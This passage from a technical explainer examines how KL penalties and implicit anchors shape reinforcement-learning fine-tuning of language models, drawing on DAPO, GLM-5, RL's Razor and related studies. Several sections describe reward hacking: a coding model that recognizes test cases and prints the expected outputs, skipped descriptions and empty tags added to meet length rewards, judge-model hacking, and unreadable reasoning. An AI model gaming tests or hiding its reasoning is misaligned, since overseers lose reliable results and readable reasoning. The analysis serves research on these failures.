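π_j(y) ∝ π_{j−1}(y)^a·π₀(y)^(1−a)·exp(r(y)/(β₁ + β₀)), where a = β₁/(β₁ + β₀)

To find where repeated rounds lead, set π_j equal to π_{j−1}. The moving penalty cancels, leaving

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β₀)

Only the fixed penalty determines where training ends. The moving penalty affects how quickly it gets there. If both penalties are set to 2, the chatbot never uses the exploit in more than 6% of its answers, however many times the developer resets the moving anchor. With the moving penalty alone, the exploit appeared in 90% of answers after four rounds.

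## What happens when training uses no anchor?

Many developers who train models to reason now set β to zero. Dymetman notes that a model trained this way can forget what the starting model could do. Such models often stay fairly close to their starting point anyway, though some runs collapse.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues for dropping the penalty. The penalty was designed for training that adjusts a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point. A model has to move far to learn to write long chains of reasoning, so the team considered the restriction unnecessary. This argument shows that the penalty has a drawback, but it doesn't show that the penalty is useless.

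The other half of the case is DAPO's reward, which doesn't come from a reward model that could be fooled. A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. To avoid errors in reading answers, the team converted about 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c. A confident tone or an invented citation can't raise the score of a wrong answer, but a lucky guess still scores 1.

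A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained with this recipe scored 50% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek run that used twice as many steps. The team's first attempt, with standard GRPO, had reached 30%. They list how many points each later change added, including eight for skipping questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. The list doesn't include removing the KL term, so the results don't show whether that helped.

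Later developers often drop the penalty for more practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the policy and the reference model didn't fit together in the memory of two GPUs. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero to follow other recent work. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools, includes the KL term in its formula but lists a coefficient of 0.0 among its settings, so anyone who read only the formula would think the model had an anchor.

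### Anchors that return at the end

*GLM-5* (2026) removed the KL term from the reasoning stage of a large model's training "to accelerate RL improvement". The rewards in that stage are binary, but judge models decide some of them, so the argument from checkable answers applies less fully than it does to DAPO.

GLM-5 then goes through further stages of reinforcement learning, for agent tasks and general conversation, and each stage can erode what the previous ones taught. A final stage repairs the damage. The finished models from earlier stages serve as teachers, and the student writes answers to prompts from each teacher's own training set. Each token in these answers is scored by

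log(π_T(y)/π(y))

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. Averaged over the student's own tokens, this score is −KL(π‖π_T). The final stage is therefore a KL penalty with no reward at all, and the teacher is the anchor. But this anchor has already been through reinforcement learning. If the reasoning stage taught the model an exploit, the last stage teaches it again.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar design. The developers train separate specialists with GRPO, at settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, and then train one model to minimize

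Σ wᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ)

where πᵢ are the specialists and wᵢ their weights. If the weights add up to one and every specialist is consulted on the same prompt, the best policy is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists:

π(y) ∝ Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ

Suppose two specialists have equal weight and mostly agree, but one produces an exploit 1% of the time and the other once in a million times. The merged model produces it about 0.01% of the time, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 0.5%. A specialist that rarely produces an exploit can suppress it in the merged model even if another has learned it, but only on prompts where the developers use both.

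GLM-5's developers also use human writing as a looser anchor. They found that training only on model-written answers leads to verbose, formulaic text, so they add answers by expert human writers to the general stage as examples of style. These examples influence the model but don't limit how far training can move it.

### When training collapses without a penalty

Liao, Xie and colleagues (*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025) trained small Qwen models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there were or which object was closest to the stool. The reward depended on the answer and, in some versions, the format. When β, the weight of the KL penalty, was 0, training collapsed easily and the format reward fell. With β = 0.0001, training stayed stable, and the two-billion-parameter model's benchmark score rose from 23.3 to 35.4, just above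 GPT-4o's 34.0.

A coefficient this small hardly restricts the optimal policy, as the discussion of reference resets showed, so it must have affected the path of training instead. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. If a model fails so badly that all its answers get the same reward, those relative scores are all zero, and only the KL term can still change the weights. Common optimizers rescale small gradients, so even a tiny penalty could then pull the model back toward the reference policy. This explanation is plausible but untested. Liao and colleagues themselves suggest that the cause may lie in the nature of visual-spatial problems, and their published evidence is one pair of training curves.

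*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse on tasks that give a reward only at the end. Without a KL term, GRPO's error rose during training. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 stabilized it, but these models were trained from scratch, so there was no trusted earlier model to anchor to. The penalty kept each model near the recent copy of itself that had generated the data. An anchor can therefore prevent collapse without being a good model, as long as it keeps the updates consistent with the samples.

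A badly implemented penalty can also cause collapse. Shah and colleagues found that training collapsed when they added one common estimate of the KL divergence to the reward. The version they found best subtracts the plain log-ratio from the reward. At β = 0.05, it beat GRPO's usual penalty by an average of 6% on the training task and 19% on college science questions for a Qwen model, and by 16% and 4% for a Llama model. A developer who finds that a KL penalty doesn't help may have used a faulty version.

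None of this stopped reward hacking. Liao and colleagues' model was supposed to describe its visual input before answering, but it sometimes skipped the description. When the researchers rewarded longer output, the model sometimes met the length requirement by adding empty tags.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks that no program can check. It trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge model, by default without a KL penalty, and evaluation by a stronger judge revealed severe reward hacking. The hacking was similar with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, so omitting an anchor of those strengths gave up little protection in that setting.

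### What still holds the policy back

When a checker scores every answer as right or wrong, any policy that is always right gets the maximum reward. With β = 0, the objective scores these policies equally, so the starting weights and the training procedure determine which one the model reaches.

The procedure favors policies close to the starting one because a model learns from its own samples. DAPO draws 16 answers to each of 512 questions per round. A behavior that occurs once in a million answers appears about once every 120 rounds, and training can't reinforce it directly until then. The limit on each update, described earlier for PPO, slows the change further. DAPO sets this limit at 1.28 times a token's previous probability. If the limit were exact, a one-in-a-million token would need at least 56 rounds to become nearly certain. With the usual factor of 1.2 it would need at least 76,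 and the team raised the factor because the lower value was restricting increases in the probability of rare tokens.

Stopping early limits the number of training rounds, but this and the other limits only slow the policy's drift from the reference. Without a KL penalty, once the policy starts exploiting a flaw in the reward, training keeps reinforcing that behavior until the developer stops the run. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model whose KL divergence from the reference grew gradually during training as the reward rose.

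### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured the strength of this implicit anchor by comparing reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Stronger models wrote the supervised answers for mathematics and chemistry. The researchers then tested abilities the models had before this training. They tested the language models on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

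Depending on the settings, a model trained with either method can lose old skills while gaining new ones, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Reinforcement learning improved the new task while the old scores hardly changed. Supervised training reached similar accuracy only by losing old skills, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss. Supervised Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions, so increasing the size within this range didn't remove it.

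To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network learned to label pictures of digits and of clothing, and was then trained on digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. How much the network forgot about clothing closely tracked the forward KL divergence from the original network to the trained one, measured on the digits. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. Reverse KL explained 93% and total variation 80%, while no measure of how much the weights had changed explained more than 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

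The labels matter because two policies that are perfect at parity can be very different distances from the original. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 16%, so it is right about parity 80% of the time. A policy that drops the odd digits and gives each even digit 20% is log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, away in reverse KL. One of the supervised datasets labeled every even digit as 0, and a policy that learned this perfectly would be log(1/0.16), or 1.8 nats, away.

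Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation by calculating which always-correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. The training method therefore seems to matter mainly through the distribution it produces.

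### Why reinforcement learning stays close

The theoretical argument starts from the set S of correct answers. Let π₀(S) be the original model's accuracy, and π₀(·|S) its distribution after discarding every wrong answer. For any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₀(·|S)) + log(1/π₀(S))

The second term is the same for every such policy. The first term is zero only if q equals π₀(·|S), so the closest perfect policy is the filtered anchor described earlier.

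Shenfeld and colleagues then treat reinforcement learning as repeatedly filtering the model's answers and fitting the model to those that remain. They prove that this procedure converges to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes that each fit is exact, or that the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. It also assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family, which a neural network's policies generally don't.

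Ordinary training takes one small step at a time instead of fitting the model fully, which changes the result. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers 60%. The filtered model keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between the correct answers. If training instead follows the gradient of average reward in small steps, adjusting a separate score for each answer, the more common correct answer gains faster. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the ratio exceeds 20 to 1, and the rarer correct answer has fallen from 10% to about 4%. Yet the policy's KL from the original is only 1.02 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point in KL and still lose much of its variety, which reconciles *RL's Razor* with the collapse described in earlier sections.

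### Learning from the model's own answers

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) independently reported a similar result and investigated its cause. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers used for supervised training. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative loss means that accuracy on the other tasks rose.

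| Model and method | Instructions: gain | Loss elsewhere | Knowledge: gain | Loss elsewhere | Arithmetic: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

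These GRPO runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare the answers within a group, learned less but also forgot little.

How recently the model had produced its training data mattered most. Supervised training on correct answers that the model wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model learning only from its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO.

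The two papers differ on how well KL predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, so KL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. When they trained a small Llama model on general knowledge, using its own initial answers led to a smaller KL divergence than using the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but more forgetting (35 points against 29). They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

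They also simulated a policy with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the first in place, but when the new target was far from both, it too began to cause forgetting. The implicit anchor is most reliable when the starting model can already do something close to the new task. It is less reliable in a long reasoning run, which DAPO's developers expect to move the model far from its start.

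### Why closeness on one task isn't safety

These experiments mostly measure whether a model keeps its earlier abilities, but a model can keep all of them and use them for something its developers don't want. Chen and colleagues also included two safety tests, which are more informative, but their headline figures average these with the other tasks.

A KL divergence measured on the training task is also weak evidence of how much the model has changed on other prompts. The emergent misalignment experiments described earlier showed that training on one narrow topic can change answers on unrelated ones. Even within the task, the divergence is an average over prompts, so a complete change of 10 nats on one prompt in 10,000 raises it by only 0.001 nats.

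A more basic problem is that closeness to the reference model doesn't depend on which answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with imperfect checkers, proves that a KL penalty limits how far the probability of hacking can move from its value under the reference, so that probability stays small only if it was small under the reference.

An implicit anchor can also favor cheating. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a problem, a programming model solves it properly once and ten times writes code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs. Both kinds of program pass the tests. The policy closest to the original model that always passes keeps this 10-to-1 ratio, so it cheats about 91% of the time. Here the preference for nearby solutions makes the outcome worse, because the exploit is nearer than the real solution.

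### Preference training without a reference model

Developers can also drop the anchor when they train on pairs of answers. Unlike DPO, SimPO, a method from 2024, uses only the policy's own probabilities. In the form that Shenfeld and colleagues tested, it maximizes

log σ(log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) − 1)

where y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. A model trained with DPO can keep its anchor's preference for the worse answer, as described earlier, but SimPO keeps pushing until the better answer is clearly more likely.

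The logistic function σ limits the change by giving a pair less weight as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. A pair has a weight of nearly 1 when the model gives the worse answer 1,000 times as often as the better one, and a weight of 0.02 when the better answer is about 150 times as likely as the worse one. The model's starting weights, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data also limit the change.

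But this limit covers only the gap between the two answers. Suppose the better answer falls from 30% to 3% and the worse one from 20% to 0.01%. The ratio improves from 1.5 to 300, so the objective is much better satisfied, yet answers that nobody compared rise from 50% of the total to 97%. A KL penalty would strongly discourage such a shift if those answers were rare under the anchor. Odds ratio preference optimization avoids part of the problem by also training the model to imitate the better answers. (It shares the abbreviation ORPO with the unrelated occupancy method described earlier.) The extra term keeps the better answers likely, but the model then depends on whoever wrote them, as in supervised training.

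On the chemistry questions, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning and moved the model much further from the original than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. SimPO and supervised fine-tuning both used answers written by other models. This result comes from one task and one small model, but it fits the finding that the implicit anchor comes mostly from a model's own recent samples, which training on a fixed set of pairs doesn't use.

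### Conventions that people don't share

In tasks that involve people, an anchor can be useful even if the reward is perfect. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each driver must move to their own left or right. They earn 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. Agents can learn this by self-play, practicing against copies of themselves. Keeping left and keeping right both earn the full reward, so agents that start from random behavior may settle on either. If they settle on the left and human drivers keep right 99% of the time, the agents will never hit their copies but will pass a human safely only 1% of the time.

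A KL penalty toward human driving can fix this if it is strong enough. Let p be the probability that an agent keeps right. Applying the usual formula, with a copy of the agent in the other car, gives

p/(1 − p) = 99·exp((2p − 1)/β)

At β = 0.2, the only solution is for the agents to keep right almost always. At β = 0.1, there is a second stable solution in which they keep left more than 99% of the time, and the penalty is too weak to move them out of it. Starting self-play from a copy of human driving would prevent them from settling on the left even at β = 0, because they would already agree on keeping right.

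The same anchor also limits improvement. Suppose people use a better way of merging only 1% of the time, and it earns 0.1 more reward whatever other drivers do. At β = 0.2, the anchored agent uses it 1.6% of the time, while an agent without a penalty would learn to always use it. A developer would want to anchor the agent to human conventions but not to human technique, and a single KL penalty applies to both.

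Conventions matter more in some games than in others. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an exact equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, including a human with unfamiliar habits. That guarantee doesn't extend to Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who reveal their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if their orders match. Agents that learned to coordinate only with each other could play well together and still fail to cooperate with people.

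### Readable reasoning

People who inspect a model's written reasoning also rely on the convention that words have their usual meanings. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the model no reason to follow that convention. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of a KL penalty on readability, and researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some ask people whether they can interpret the reasoning, while others ask an AI judge whether a person could follow it. Reasoning can also look coherent line by line but skip steps that only a stronger model could fill in.

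The closest evidence comes from *DAPO*, which reports gibberish and repeated words in very long answers. It attributes this partly to GRPO averaging the loss within each answer, which gives each token in a long answer less weight and so penalizes bad text there too weakly. Weighting all tokens equally, without restoring the KL term, made the growth in length healthier, but the paper doesn't report a separate measure of readability.

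In theory, even a small penalty should help a lot. Suppose the starting model reasons unreadably once in 1,000 answers, and is right 90% of the time when it does and 30% of the time otherwise. With a right-or-wrong reward, the KL-penalized optimum keeps the anchor's proportions among correct answers, so unreadable reasoning becomes at most about three times as common, however small β is. With β = 0, a policy that always reasons unreadably is also optimal if it is always right, and training may well move toward it because unreadable attempts succeed more often and are reinforced more. The penalty's protection depends on training reaching the penalized optimum, and at the low values of β common in practice, many runs don't.
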